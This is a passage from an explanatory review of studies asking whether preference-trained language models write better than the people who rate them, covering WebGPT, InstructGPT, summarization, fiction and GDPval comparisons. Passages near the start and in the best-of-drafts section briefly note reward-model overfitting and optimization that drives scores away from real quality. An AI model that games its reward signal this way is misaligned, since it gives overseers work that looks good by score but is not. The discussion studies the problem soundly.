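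For the comparison, the researchers hired freelance writers from outside the crowdworker pool through Upwork, based on successful past work and good reviews. After seeing some examples, the freelancers wrote both sides of conversations between a person and a nearly ideal assistant. The researchers then removed the assistant's final reply from each conversation and had their models write new ones.

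Bai and colleagues selected replies in a way that favored the models less than the WebGPT experiment did. They generated 17 replies and used the one their reward model ranked in the middle, so crowdworkers saw a typical reply rather than the best of many. The crowdworkers preferred the replies of the assistant trained on both kinds of choices to the writers' replies 56% of the time, and those of the assistant trained only for helpfulness 51% of the time. Bai and colleagues judged the models and the writers roughly comparable.

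The researchers had several reservations about even this modest result. The two win rates did not fit well with how the assistants compared in other tests, presumably because the writers' prompts differed from the crowdworkers' usual conversations. The researchers thought many of the prompts were "softball questions" that a model could easily handle. Many conversations also seemed unrealistic to them, because people would get little practical value from asking an AI system for that kind of help. They thought their models still fell well short of what a sophisticated human assistant could provide over chat.

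In one conversation, a user asks how fracking works and whether it is bad for the environment. The human writer's reply admits to not knowing exactly how it works, then gives a statistic about spills and accidents that the researchers found a bit misleading. The model's reply describes how fracking injects high-pressure water and chemicals into the ground, and covers both the jobs and the pollution. The researchers thought the model's reply might simply be better. That seems right, but the writer had good reviews for writing and no particular knowledge of oil extraction.

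The model's reply to a question about the word "gaol" contained subtle mistakes that the researchers thought most readers could not catch without looking things up. It could also make obvious mistakes, such as answering yes when the researchers tried to trip it up by asking whether five is greater than seven. When they objected, it gave a muddled explanation that ended by calling five the smaller number. Crowdworkers could slightly prefer this model to hired writers because the writers' conversations rarely tested it this way.

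The reward model also tended to score the assistants' replies above the writers'. Bai and colleagues suspected that this was largely overfitting, since training had pushed the assistants toward whatever the reward model scored highly, including replies it overrated. Their suspicion was about the scores, but the crowdworkers' votes have a related weakness because the crowdworkers came from the same pool that had supplied the training comparisons.

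The writers and the raters were different people, so the 56% does not directly measure how well the crowdworkers would have written the replies themselves. The writers probably wrote at least as well as a typical crowdworker. If so, the assistant would have done at least about as well as its raters on these easy prompts, but the experiment did not test this.

### What InstructGPT was compared with

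InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations, rank the models' outputs and carry out the main evaluations. This arrangement was well suited to testing whether a model writes better than its raters, because the researchers could have shown contractors a colleague's demonstration next to the model's output for the same prompt and asked which was better.

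The InstructGPT results include no comparison with human-written texts. Every head-to-head result compares InstructGPT with another model. The table gives the win rates for the largest version, which has 175 billion parameters, against models of the same size.

| InstructGPT's opponent | InstructGPT's win rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with a prompt designed to make it follow instructions | 71% |
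| GPT-3 trained to imitate the contractors' demonstrations | 73% |
| GPT-3 trained on FLAN, a collection of standard language tasks | 78% |
| GPT-3 trained on T0, another such collection | 79% |
| The contractors' own demonstrations | Not reported |

The study's best-known finding is that contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the full GPT-3, which is more than 100 times as large. This is strong evidence that training on feedback can improve a model's usefulness more than a great increase in size. Because this comparison was between two models, it does not show that InstructGPT wrote better than the people who rated it.

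The study does offer some evidence that a model can please people other than those whose choices trained it. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of raters who had produced none of the training data, and these raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first group. The researchers also trained reward models on the choices of four-fifths of the contractors and tested them on the choices of the rest. The models' accuracy fell slightly, from 72.4% for contractors whose choices they had trained on to 69.6% for the others.

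InstructGPT's 73% win rate over the imitation model doesn't show that it beat the demonstrators. An imitation model can be worse than the people it copies, as WebGPT's probably was, so a model that beats it may only match those people. By the formula for reward scores, InstructGPT would beat the demonstrators only if raters preferred the demonstrations to the imitation model less than 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues do not report that preference rate either.

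The reward model's scores cannot show whether the outputs were better than the human demonstrations. The researchers shifted the scores so that the demonstrations averaged zero. A positive score therefore means that an output scored higher than the average demonstration. But the reward model was trained on rankings of models' outputs, not on comparisons between those outputs and human texts, so its scores for demonstrations may be unreliable. Reinforcement learning also trains a model to raise its score, so a positive score at the end of training is expected even if the writing is no better than a person's.

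Ouyang and colleagues judged human writing once, when they were hiring. Candidates wrote responses to a few sensitive prompts, and the researchers rated these from 1 to 7, with a soft cutoff of 6. They did not compare the responses with a model's.

The closest thing to a comparison is a set of five prompts printed with both a contractor's demonstration and an output from InstructGPT. The researchers chose these from 15 to show a range of tasks and did not pick the outputs for quality. There are no ratings, but a reader can compare the texts, and the demonstrations hold up well:

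- **A shopping list from a recipe for stuffed zucchini.** The contractor listed the main ingredients, with a letter missing from "zucchini". InstructGPT began with an oven temperature, then gave a list with invented quantities, such as eight zucchini and a pound of beef.
- **Questions about an article on the death of Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg.** Asked what she had told her granddaughter, the contractor quoted her wish that nobody replace her until a new president took office. InstructGPT called it a plea for the president not to replace her before his term ended, which blurs the point about a new president.
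- **One good and one bad trend in the job market.** The contractor took both from the passage but got one number slightly wrong. InstructGPT offered larger recent job gains as the good trend, although the passage says that the pace of gains had slowed.
- **A sentence using the word "serendipity".** The contractor wrote one sentence. InstructGPT wrote a definition and then a long example.
- **The cause of the "anxiety lump" people feel under stress.** The contractor named specific mechanisms involving the throat muscles and the vagus nerve. InstructGPT listed general factors such as stress and biological predisposition.

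Five examples are too few to show whether InstructGPT or the contractors would have won overall, but they give no reason to assume that the model would have. A rater might have liked InstructGPT's fuller answers. The contractors' texts were often very short, with a median of 18 tokens on prompts that contractors had written and 39 on prompts from customers. A fair test would have needed to separate the quality of the answers from their length.

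### More recent comparisons

The models in these experiments are now far out of date, but some recent work has made similar comparisons with newer ones. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) is a field study of Community Notes, the system on X in which contributors write short notes correcting or adding context to posts, and rate one another's notes. The human notes and the ratings therefore come from the same community, somewhat like WebGPT's demonstrators and raters, who came from the same pool.

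Raters who found a note at least somewhat helpful could add tags explaining why. They tagged a language model's notes as citing good sources more often than human notes on the same posts (58.2% against 51.2% on average), and as unbiased slightly more often (48.3% against 45.5%). These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are small, and raters add tags based on their impressions of the sources, without checking whether the note is right. The model also sometimes found a factual problem in a post but missed the social context that determines whether the post needs a correction, and better sourcing does not fix this.

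Longer conversations may favor human writers. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025) supplemented its human ratings by using a language model to judge further scenarios. The judge preferred the human-authored replies throughout, and its ratings of the model-written replies fell as the conversations went on, while its ratings of the human ones stayed stable. An AI judge's preferences can't stand in for a win rate among human raters. But Bai and colleagues' comparison could not have detected a decline over several turns, because their models supplied only the last reply in conversations that people had written.

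## Does the result hold against skilled writers and expert judges?

The early models' large leads mostly disappeared against better writers, who matched or beat them. Expert judges were also harder to please than ordinary readers. In a 2025 study of literary prose, writers with graduate training clearly preferred their peers' work to that of ordinary chatbots, but slightly preferred a model's work after researchers trained it on books by the author it was imitating. On office work, experts rated the best model of mid-2025 almost as highly as experienced professionals, and newer models have done better.

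### How good were the human texts?

On news articles, the human reference summaries were poor enough that a model could beat them without any preference training. In Stiennon and colleagues' ratings out of 7, T5 trained only to imitate such references scored higher than the references, with summaries of almost exactly the same length. Simply copying the article's first three sentences scored higher still.

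The researchers were surprised and checked whether their raters had made a mistake. In 20 of 143 cases, raters had scored the opening sentences at least three points above the reference, while they had scored the reference at least three points higher in only 7. The raters' explanations for the 20 cases made sense. Thirteen of those references left out a key point of the article, and ten added information not in it, so at least three did both.

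The news sites wrote these texts as bullet-point highlights rather than summaries, often for readers who had already seen the headline, and the dataset leaves the headlines out. Stiennon and colleagues had even told raters to care less about whether the sentences flowed. Length explains part of the gap, since the opening sentences were about 50% longer than the references. But after adjusting for length, the researchers still estimated that the opening sentences would score 5.68, slightly above the references' 5.54.

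Another popular news collection, XSUM, has worse problems. Its makers used the bold opening of each BBC article as the summary and removed it from the article, so the remaining text doesn't support facts that appeared only in the opening. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, asked raters whether each of 100 XSUM references was faithful to its article. The average was 0.37, on a scale where 1 means that every rater said yes. Instruct Davinci, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, scored 0.97 when simply asked for a summary. When the researchers first showed it five of the references as examples, its score fell to 0.77. Poor human texts therefore make models look good by comparison and also worsen any model that learns from them.

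Reddit users wrote the summaries of their own posts for other users of the forum, without pay or instructions. The label "human summaries" makes this easy to overlook. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022) reports that InstructGPT beat human summaries only 35% of the time. Those summaries were also Reddit users' own, so the low win rate doesn't reflect a higher standard of human writing.

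The 2022 study tested a different way of learning from people. Two of the researchers wrote criticisms of 100 model summaries, and InstructGPT rewrote each summary 20 times using the criticism. The researchers kept the rewrite closest in meaning to the criticism and fine-tuned GPT-3 on the 100 results. The new model's summaries won 51% of comparisons with summaries by Reddit users. One author made all these judgments, on 100 posts. The standard error was 5 points, so the true figure could plausibly be between about 41% and 61%.

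InstructGPT's loss is probably real, though. In a separate test, two other authors preferred its summaries to those of Reddit users 39% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues' larger model had won about 70% of comparisons against summaries of the same kind, after training specifically for this task on tens of thousands of careful judgments. General-purpose assistants of the period lacked this training and could lose even to casual writers.

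### Paying people to write better summaries

For *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023), the same group hired experienced annotators from the labeling company Surge AI, who wrote what they considered an ideal summary of each post in at most 48 tokens. Evaluators preferred these to the Reddit users' summaries 72% of the time.

This is about the same margin by which raters had preferred the 2020 model to Reddit users. If the formula for reward scores held across the two studies, the 2020 model would have won about 48% of comparisons with the hired annotators. This is only a rough estimate because the studies used different raters and samples of posts. It suggests that the 2020 model wrote about as well as a paid person trying to do a good job, and that the Reddit users' low effort contributed a lot to its 70% win rate against them.

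Scheurer and colleagues also used 698 posts to compare the hired annotators directly with several systems, all versions of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters.

| System | Win rate against hired annotators |
|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned model, with no further training | 22.5% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on that model's summaries | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on the annotators' summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on rewrites that used the annotators' criticisms | 31.3% |
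| The model trained on rewrites, with best-of-64 selection | 50.8% |

The last result comes from a separate round of evaluation and has a standard error of 1.9 points. Only this system matched the annotators, and it made 64 attempts at each post, from which a reward model chose one. The 22.5% in the first row is roughly consistent with the earlier results. If InstructGPT wins 35% to 39% against Reddit users, and the hired annotators win 72% against them, the formula gives InstructGPT 17% to 20% against the annotators.

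### The baseline that cost too much

These results help fill a gap in the 2020 experiment, where the feedback model learned from paid judgments and the imitation model from Reddit users' unpaid summaries. A fairer test would have compared the feedback model with one fine-tuned on demonstrations that took raters a similar amount of time, but Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to collect them. Without that test, we can't tell how much of the feedback model's lead came from learning from comparisons and how much from paying people to work carefully.

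Scheurer and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison in 2023. For each of 5,000 posts, one annotator chose between two model summaries, criticized a third and wrote a new summary. The same people therefore supplied both the comparisons and the demonstrations.

Fine-tuning on the demonstrations helped little. A model fine-tuned on 5,000 summaries by the hired annotators won 28.9% of comparisons with the annotators' summaries, and one fine-tuned on the instruction-tuned model's own summaries won 27.3%, a difference well within the margin of error. The comparison data were more useful. A reward model trained on them picked the best of 64 summaries from the instruction-tuned model, and the summaries it picked did better than those from any of the fine-tuned models on their own.

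The test still favored the comparisons in some ways. Sampling 64 summaries takes far more computing than generating one, and the two methods started from different models because OpenAI did not let customers fine-tune the instruction-tuned one. But writing a summary probably takes longer than choosing between two, so 5,000 demonstrations likely cost more than 5,000 comparisons. Better demonstrations alone probably would not have closed the gap in the 2020 experiment, at least at this scale, though it is still unknown how much they would have narrowed it.

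### Freelance writers and a split among raters

Zhang and colleagues set a higher standard for human-written news summaries by hiring six freelance writers through Upwork. The writers had experience with blog posts, product descriptions or similar work and had written the best summaries in a trial round, but they were not journalists or professional editors. They summarized each article in about 50 words, as if for a newsletter, and received $4 for an estimated 12 to 15 minutes of work.

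The writers' summaries were compared with summaries by Instruct Davinci. The researchers wanted both sets to be the same length, but the model kept exceeding its word limit, so they asked it for 25 words to get about 50. In the end, the writers' summaries averaged 53.2 words and the model's averaged 52.0.

Six raters each compared the same 100 pairs without knowing who had written which summary. Overall, they preferred the writers' summaries and the model's equally often. This is a much better result for the model than the 22.5% in the study of Reddit posts, but Instruct Davinci was a later model and was summarizing news. It also copied heavily, which works well on news. The average stretch of text copied from the article was 12.1 words long in its summaries and 2.1 in the writers'. The writers often paraphrased and, in a sample the researchers examined by hand, never copied a whole sentence.

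The result was even because raters disagreed about which summaries were better, not because they found them equally good. Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. It was 0.07 for overall preference. Individual raters had fairly stable preferences, some for the model and some for the writers, and these canceled out in the average. Raters agreed more about which summary contained more information, with an alpha of 0.32, so they probably weren't just choosing carelessly.

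One of the six raters had also written summaries for the study. This person paraphrased like the other writers, yet 57% of the time preferred the model's summaries, which copied heavily from the source text. People evidently don't always write the kind of summary they most like to read.

The earlier method of correcting a win rate for random error assumes that one text in each pair really is better, so it does not apply when agreement is this low. The 50% here reflects the mix of tastes among six people, and a different six might have favored either side. Zhang and colleagues suggest that tests on summaries of single news articles may be reaching their limits for this reason.

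### Readers trained in creative writing

Literary prose is a harder test because style matters more in it. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading US Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programs in creative writing. Each assignment was to write a passage of up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 well-known authors, such as Han Kang, Salman Rushdie or Margaret Atwood. Three MFA writers imitated each author. They earned $75 per passage and had no time limit.

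GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions as the writers. These contained 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what the passage should contain. That account came from a real passage by the author, which neither the writers nor the models saw.

The 28 MFA writers and 516 college-educated readers recruited online then compared the passages in pairs, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. The MFA writers never judged their own work. For some pairs, participants chose the better-written passage, and for others they also saw the author's original and chose the passage closer to its style. Readers gave a short written reason for each choice, and the researchers excluded people who rushed or used AI to write their reasons. The MFA writers made 1,440 of the 10,920 judgments.

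Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, which look more dramatic than the win rates behind them. Suppose readers choose the AI passage 74% of the time. The odds of choosing it are 0.74 / 0.26, or 2.85, and the odds of choosing the human passage are 0.26 / 0.74, or 0.35. Dividing the first by the second gives about 8.1. The odds ratio is therefore the square of the AI passage's own odds, and

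win rate = √(odds ratio) / (1 + √(odds ratio)).

This reproduces the paper's win rates for the fine-tuned model, so it should also work for the chatbots. The chatbots' odds ratios were 0.16 on style and 0.13 on quality among MFA writers, and 1.06 and 1.82 among general readers.

| AI passage and question | Win rate among MFA writers | Win rate among general readers |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots given instructions: closer to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
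| Chatbots given instructions: better written | 27% | 57% |
| Model fine-tuned on the author's books: closer to the author's style | 74% | 80% |
| Model fine-tuned on the author's books: better written | 58% | 70% |

The two groups of readers disagreed about the chatbots' passages. The MFA writers preferred human prose almost three-quarters of the time, while the general readers couldn't tell whose style was closer and somewhat preferred the chatbots' writing. Researchers would have concluded that chatbots already wrote better than trained writers if they had asked only general readers, and the opposite if they had asked only MFA writers.

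The MFA writers also agreed with one another about quality much more than general readers did, scoring 0.41 compared with 0.08 on a measure where 0 again means chance. They may have noticed real faults that others missed, or they may have learned a common taste in their programs. We can't tell which from the level of agreement, and for fiction it isn't obvious that the two differ.

The researchers then fine-tuned a separate version of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 authors. They bought the books, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each. Each model then learned to write the passages from their descriptions. The researchers left the passages that the writers had worked from out of the training data, and checked that the models' output did not copy the author's text. The median cost was $81 per author.

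After this, both groups preferred the AI passages. The MFA writers chose the AI passage as better written 58% of the time, up sharply from 27%. The 95% interval for the 58% is about 52% to 63%, so their preference was clear but modest.

Several features of the design favored the fine-tuned model. It learned from all the author's published books, while the MFA writers received only 20 excerpts in their instructions. GPT-4o also edited each finished passage to fix errors, awkward phrasing and logical inconsistencies, and the researchers regenerated any passage that left out required content. The writers are not reported to have had an editor. All the fine-tuning results also depend on 30 AI texts, one from each fine-tuned model. The MFA writers made 270 quality judgments of these texts.

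The AI passages were ahead on quality for 28 of the 30 authors, but this count mostly reflects what general readers thought, because it combines both groups and each pair had 21 general readers for every 3 MFA writers.

Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that fine-tuning worked because it removed patterns typical of AI prose. The detection program Pangram identified 97% of the chatbots' passages as AI-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned models' passages. Among the chatbots' passages, MFA writers least liked the ones that were easiest to detect, whereas general readers did not mark those down. But the density of clichés explained only about 16% of the link between detection and the MFA writers' choices, and three measured features together explained about 25%, leaving most of the link unexplained.

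The task was also limited to imitation. An MFA writer who produces a weaker imitation of Margaret Atwood than a model trained on all her books may still write better in their own voice, and 450-word passages don't test plot or character over a whole novel. The study shows that a model trained on enough of the right text can outdo skilled writers, as judged by skilled readers, at short passages in someone else's style.

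Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a blind 2026 New York Times quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI text. The readers chose to take the quiz, so they are not a random sample, but the result is close to the 57% preference for AI text among general readers in this study.

Experts in a subject may judge differently from experts in prose. For *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) had GPT-3.5 improve passages from language technology papers, then asked 20 people from that field to rate the originals and the edited versions. Overall, the raters found the edited versions more understandable and more exciting, even though they expressed negative views of language models. This was a small pilot, and the model started from text a researcher had already written. Still, the result suggests that the MFA writers'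 dislike of chatbot prose came from their training in style and won't necessarily extend to experts who read mainly for information.

### Office work and freelance projects

Most people who write for a living produce documents such as reports, legal memos and spreadsheets with notes. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of such work that OpenAI built, with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product. People with an average of 14 years' experience in these occupations wrote the tasks, based on their own work, and supplied the finished product for each. The average task takes an expert about seven hours.

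For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared the human's work with models' versions, all unlabeled. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. This avoids two weaknesses of earlier experiments, since the human texts came from experienced professionals and the raters knew what good work in the field looks like. The raters agreed with each other 71% of the time, close to the 73% in the 2020 summarization study.

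The best of the seven models was Claude Opus 4.1, released in 2025. Raters judged its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. Unlike the win rates used so far, this figure counts every tie as a success. Counting ties as half would lower it, so Claude was still somewhat behind the professionals.

The models often lost for mundane reasons. Raters most often rejected the work of Claude, Gemini and Grok because it did not fully follow the instructions, and Gemini's and Grok's responses sometimes lacked a promised file. GPT-5 lost mainly on formatting. Over half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had glaring layout errors. When Patwardhan and colleagues added a general prompt telling GPT-5 to check its files by viewing them as images, the black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with glaring layout errors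 fell to 64%, and raters preferred its work about 5 percentage points more often.

The comparisons were not perfectly blind. OpenAI's models used many dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. Experts could sometimes have guessed which version was written by AI, and their opinion of AI writing could then have influenced their judgments.

These scores are now more than a year old. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that experts rated the work of its newer model GPT-5.2 as good as or better than the professionals' in 70.9% of GDPval comparisons. According to an October 2026 EconoTimes report, OpenAI gave no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, so there is no official comparison of that model with professionals on these tasks.

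In October 2025, Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released the Remote Labor Index, which tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as game development, architecture, animation and data analysis. The best agent produced work that a reasonable client would accept on 2.5% of them, far below GDPval's 47.6% in the same month. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so the 2.5% does not describe current systems, but the gap between the two results needs explaining.

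Much of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. GDPval covers computer work that one person can finish alone, and each request includes all the background needed. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks that depend on proprietary software, talking to other people or a lot of unwritten knowledge, and they found that models did worse when the request gave less context. The freelance projects were larger, averaging nearly 30 hours of human work, and many required 3D models, video or working software. A single error can make such a project unusable, while a report with a weak paragraph can still be better than the report it is compared with.

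Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, object to choosing tasks by their share of the economy. They argue that a test of leading models should concentrate on the fields where those models will matter most, such as chip design, cybersecurity and materials science. On their test of such fields, released in November 2026, the best model scored 12%. Professionals might also fail most of these very hard tasks, so only a comparison with their work on the same tasks could show whether they would do better.

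In GDPval, the professional who wrote each request had also produced the work it asked for, and so knew exactly what the request meant. A colleague given only the request might have done worse, and would have been a fairer comparison for the model.

### How much of this comes from preference training?

None of the recent wins over professionals can be credited to preference training alone, because developers now train their models in many ways. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Much of that reinforcement learning may have used problems with checkable answers instead of human preferences. In GDPval, OpenAI's models could also search the web and run code, and both GPT-5 and the older o3 did better when they spent more effort on reasoning.

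The same uncertainty applies to some of the older results. Zhang and colleagues found that training models to follow instructions mattered more for summaries than model size did, but OpenAI had not published exactly how it trained Instruct Davinci. Zhang and colleagues suggested that the model's success might be due to human feedback, better training texts, or training on many kinds of task.

In the fiction study, GPT-4o had already been through preference training when it lost to the MFA writers. It beat them after supervised fine-tuning taught it to imitate books by some of the best living authors. This seems at odds with the 2023 summarization results, where 5,000 good demonstrations barely helped. But the fiction models learned from whole books by writers far better than a hired annotator, and each model had to master only one style.

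To isolate the effect of preference training, a study would have to compare two versions of one model, differing only in that step, against the same skilled writers and with the same expert raters. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) compared InstructGPT with a version trained only on demonstrations, but they did not include human texts. GDPval includes work by professionals and uses expert raters, but it compares finished models from different companies.

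## How can a model write better than the people whose judgments trained it?

WebGPT did slightly better than its demonstrators, even though people from the same pool supplied all the judgments used to train its reward model. This can happen in at least four ways. A model can leave out the random mistakes of the people it imitates, pick the best of many drafts, learn from many people's judgments, and draw on skill it gained in pretraining. These usually work together, so experiments rarely show how much each contributed. All four require people's choices to favor better texts at least slightly.

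### Leaving out other people's mistakes

One might expect a model that only imitates people to do no better than the best of them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, found an exception in chess, where ratings measure skill without relying on anyone's opinion. (This is a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who studied news summaries.)

Researchers trained small language models to continue written records of chess games from the website Lichess. Each model's training data included only games between players rated up to a limit of 1000, 1300 or 1500. They gave the models neither the rules nor a view of the board. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, and it lost a game if it could not produce a legal move in five tries.

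The models trained only on players rated up to 1000 or 1300 reached ratings of around 1500, but only at a low temperature. Temperature controls how strongly a model favors its most probable choices. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move about as often as it predicts the players would. Near 0, it almost always plays the most likely move.

Suppose 100 players face the same position. Sixty find the best move, and the other 40 each make a different mistake. A model that reproduces this mix plays the best move 60% of the time, which makes it an average player. A model that always plays the most common move finds the best one every time. But if 60 of the players make the same mistake, the second model always makes it.

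Most of the benefit came from a few positions. In the 1000 model's games, lowering the temperature from 1 to nearly 0 raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players mostly play reasonably but lose through occasional blunders.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500, however, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues think this is because stronger players' choices vary less. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but the same isn't true of a 1500 player compared with a 2000 player. In common positions, moves varied most in the 1000 dataset and least in the 1500 dataset. The explanation is plausible but not well tested, because the comparison covers only three datasets and leaves out most of the middle game. The researchers say their results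 show "just denoising of errors" and no ability to find solutions beyond a human expert.

Nakano and colleagues conceded that imitation alone might have beaten WebGPT's demonstrators in this way, "by producing a less noisy policy". The effect seems weaker in writing than in chess. Stiennon and colleagues used a temperature of 0 for all their models in the final evaluation, and their largest imitation model still won only 43% of comparisons with Reddit users' summaries. One reason may be that a chess position often has only one or two good moves, while a post has thousands of good summaries, none of which is the most common. Always looking for the likeliest text can also make a model repeat itself.

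T5's news summaries may be an exception. Raters scored them above the references T5 had learned from, some of which contained facts that were not in the article. A model cannot predict such facts, so it may tend to leave them out.

### Picking the best of many drafts

Best-of-n sampling can produce good writing from a mediocre writer and a mediocre judge. Suppose the quality of a model's drafts follows a normal distribution. If the model writes 64 drafts and a perfect judge picks the best one, that draft will on average be about 2.34 standard deviations above the mean, which is better than about 99% of drafts.

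A real judge's scores track quality only partly. If scores and quality are both normally distributed with correlation ρ, a draft that scores s standard deviations above the mean has an expected quality ρ × s standard deviations above the mean. So

expected gain = ρ × (expected highest score among n drafts).

| Drafts | Perfect judge (ρ = 1) | Mediocre judge (ρ = 0.5) | Useless judge (ρ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
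| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 | 0 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.17 | 0 |

A judge whose ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with quality picks the better of two random drafts only about 67% of the time (1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation). Yet when this judge chooses from 64 drafts, the improvement over the average draft is slightly larger than when a perfect judge chooses from four. If the judge's own writing is one standard deviation better than the model's average draft, the draft chosen from the 64 will usually be better than what the judge typically writes.

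Generating more drafts doesn't help if the judge's ratings are unrelated to quality. If the judge tends to prefer worse drafts, with a correlation of −0.5 between ratings and quality, the chosen draft would be about 1.2 standard deviations below average.

WebGPT's single answers were probably worse than the demonstrators', but selecting the highest-scoring of several answers made its final answers better than theirs. Reinforcement learning instead trains the model to produce high-scoring answers. Stiennon and colleagues found that selection and reinforcement learning produced summaries of similar quality when they reached the same average reward.

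The calculation assumes that a judge is as reliable on extreme drafts as on ordinary ones, which is often false. ROUGE, which scores overlap with a human reference, agreed with raters on about 57% of pairs of summaries from imitation models. If the raters were always right, ROUGE's correlation with quality would be about 0.22, and picking the best of 64 summaries should improve quality by about half a standard deviation. But when the researchers selected summaries by ROUGE, quality peaked early and at a much lower level than with reward models. Reward models also become unreliable under heavy optimization, and an early one's scores ended up negatively correlated with raters' preferences.

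### Combining many people's judgments

Suppose that each rater picks the better of two texts 84% of the time, the figure estimated earlier for the summarization study, and that their errors are independent. A majority of three raters would then be right 93% of the time, and a majority of five 97%. A majority is more accurate than a single rater only if raters are right more than half the time. If each were right 40% of the time, a majority of three would be right only 35% of the time.

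In practice, a majority of three raised agreement with the researchers only from 72% to 77%, partly because the researchers made mistakes too.

Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one judgment per comparison, to cover as many comparisons as possible. The reward model therefore combines judgments by learning what raters tend to prefer across tens of thousands of comparisons, rather than by counting votes on each pair. If one rater carelessly chooses a summary that misses the point, many other comparisons will outweigh that choice.

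Some of the study's findings support this. Low-confidence judgments were less useful than confident ones, but including them still improved the reward model. Leaving out the raters who agreed least with others did not improve it. Even weak judgments seem to have contained some useful information.

But the largest of these reward models was only beginning to approach the accuracy of a single rater. If it had removed all the random error, it would have predicted a rater's choices better than a second rater could. By the earlier estimate, a perfect judge would agree with a rater 84% of the time, while two raters agree 73% of the time. So the reward model's main advantage in 2020 was probably its ability to score a million summaries consistently and cheaply, rather than better judgment.

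### Drawing on what the model already knows

Selecting among drafts only helps if the model can write a good one. Most of that ability comes from pretraining. Nakano and colleagues call pretrained models "crucial" to WebGPT because the models could already largely understand what they read and put together an answer before anyone demonstrated the task.

Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, points out in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that InstructGPT needed only about 50,000 comparisons to outdo a model more than 100 times its size. A choice between two texts carries at most one bit of information, so 50,000 choices carry at most about 6 kilobytes, the size of a text of roughly 1,000 words. That is far too little to teach a model medicine or grammar, but it may be enough to show the model which kinds of text people want, among the many it can already write.

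Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, tested how much the starting model matters. They trained two models of similar size, Llama 7B and Mistral 7B, on an AI judge's choices between responses. Then they swapped the data, so each model learned from choices between the other's responses. The figures below are win rates against an older OpenAI model.

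| Starting model | Trained on choices between its own responses | Trained on choices between the other model's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 71.1% | 68.5% |
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |

Swapping the data changed little, and Mistral stayed more than 20 points ahead. So the same kind of feedback led to much better results with one model than with the other.

A model's answer can also include information that its raters and the writers it is compared with don't have, as the Anthropic assistant's answer about fracking did. A crowdworker could see that this answer was more informative than the freelance writer's without knowing much about fracking, but might not have been able to tell whether it was correct.

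### Is judging really easier than writing?

The case for preference training rests largely on the idea that people can judge writing better than they can write. Meta's developers came to this view while training Llama 2, a family of chat models released in 2023. Many had at first preferred to train on demonstrations, which are answers written by people, because a written answer contains more information than a choice between two answers. But even skilled annotators wrote answers of uneven quality, and a model fine-tuned on them learned to copy the bad ones too.

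The developers thought that annotators differed less when they compared answers than when they wrote them. The reward model quickly learned to give the worst kinds of answers low scores, and training gradually removed those answers from the model's output. The model could also write in ways that even the best annotators would not have thought of, and annotators could still say whether they liked the result. The developers compared this to art, which people can appreciate and criticize without being accomplished artists.

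They also argued that a model trained on demonstrations can't learn to write better than the best annotators. The chess study shows that this limit is not strict, but it seems to hold more closely for writing, since the models trained to imitate Reddit summaries and WebGPT's demonstrations did worse than the people they imitated.

Leike claims more broadly that "evaluation is easier than generation" in many areas of life. Spectators can see who is winning a football match without being able to play well, and shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build. His most detailed example is peer review. He estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, takes at least 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review. Yet two committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time.

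Much of the 77% agreement could arise by chance. If each committee accepted a random quarter of the papers, they would agree on about 63% of them (0.25² + 0.75² = 0.625). The reviewers do detect some real differences between papers in their 12 hours, but they also miss a lot.

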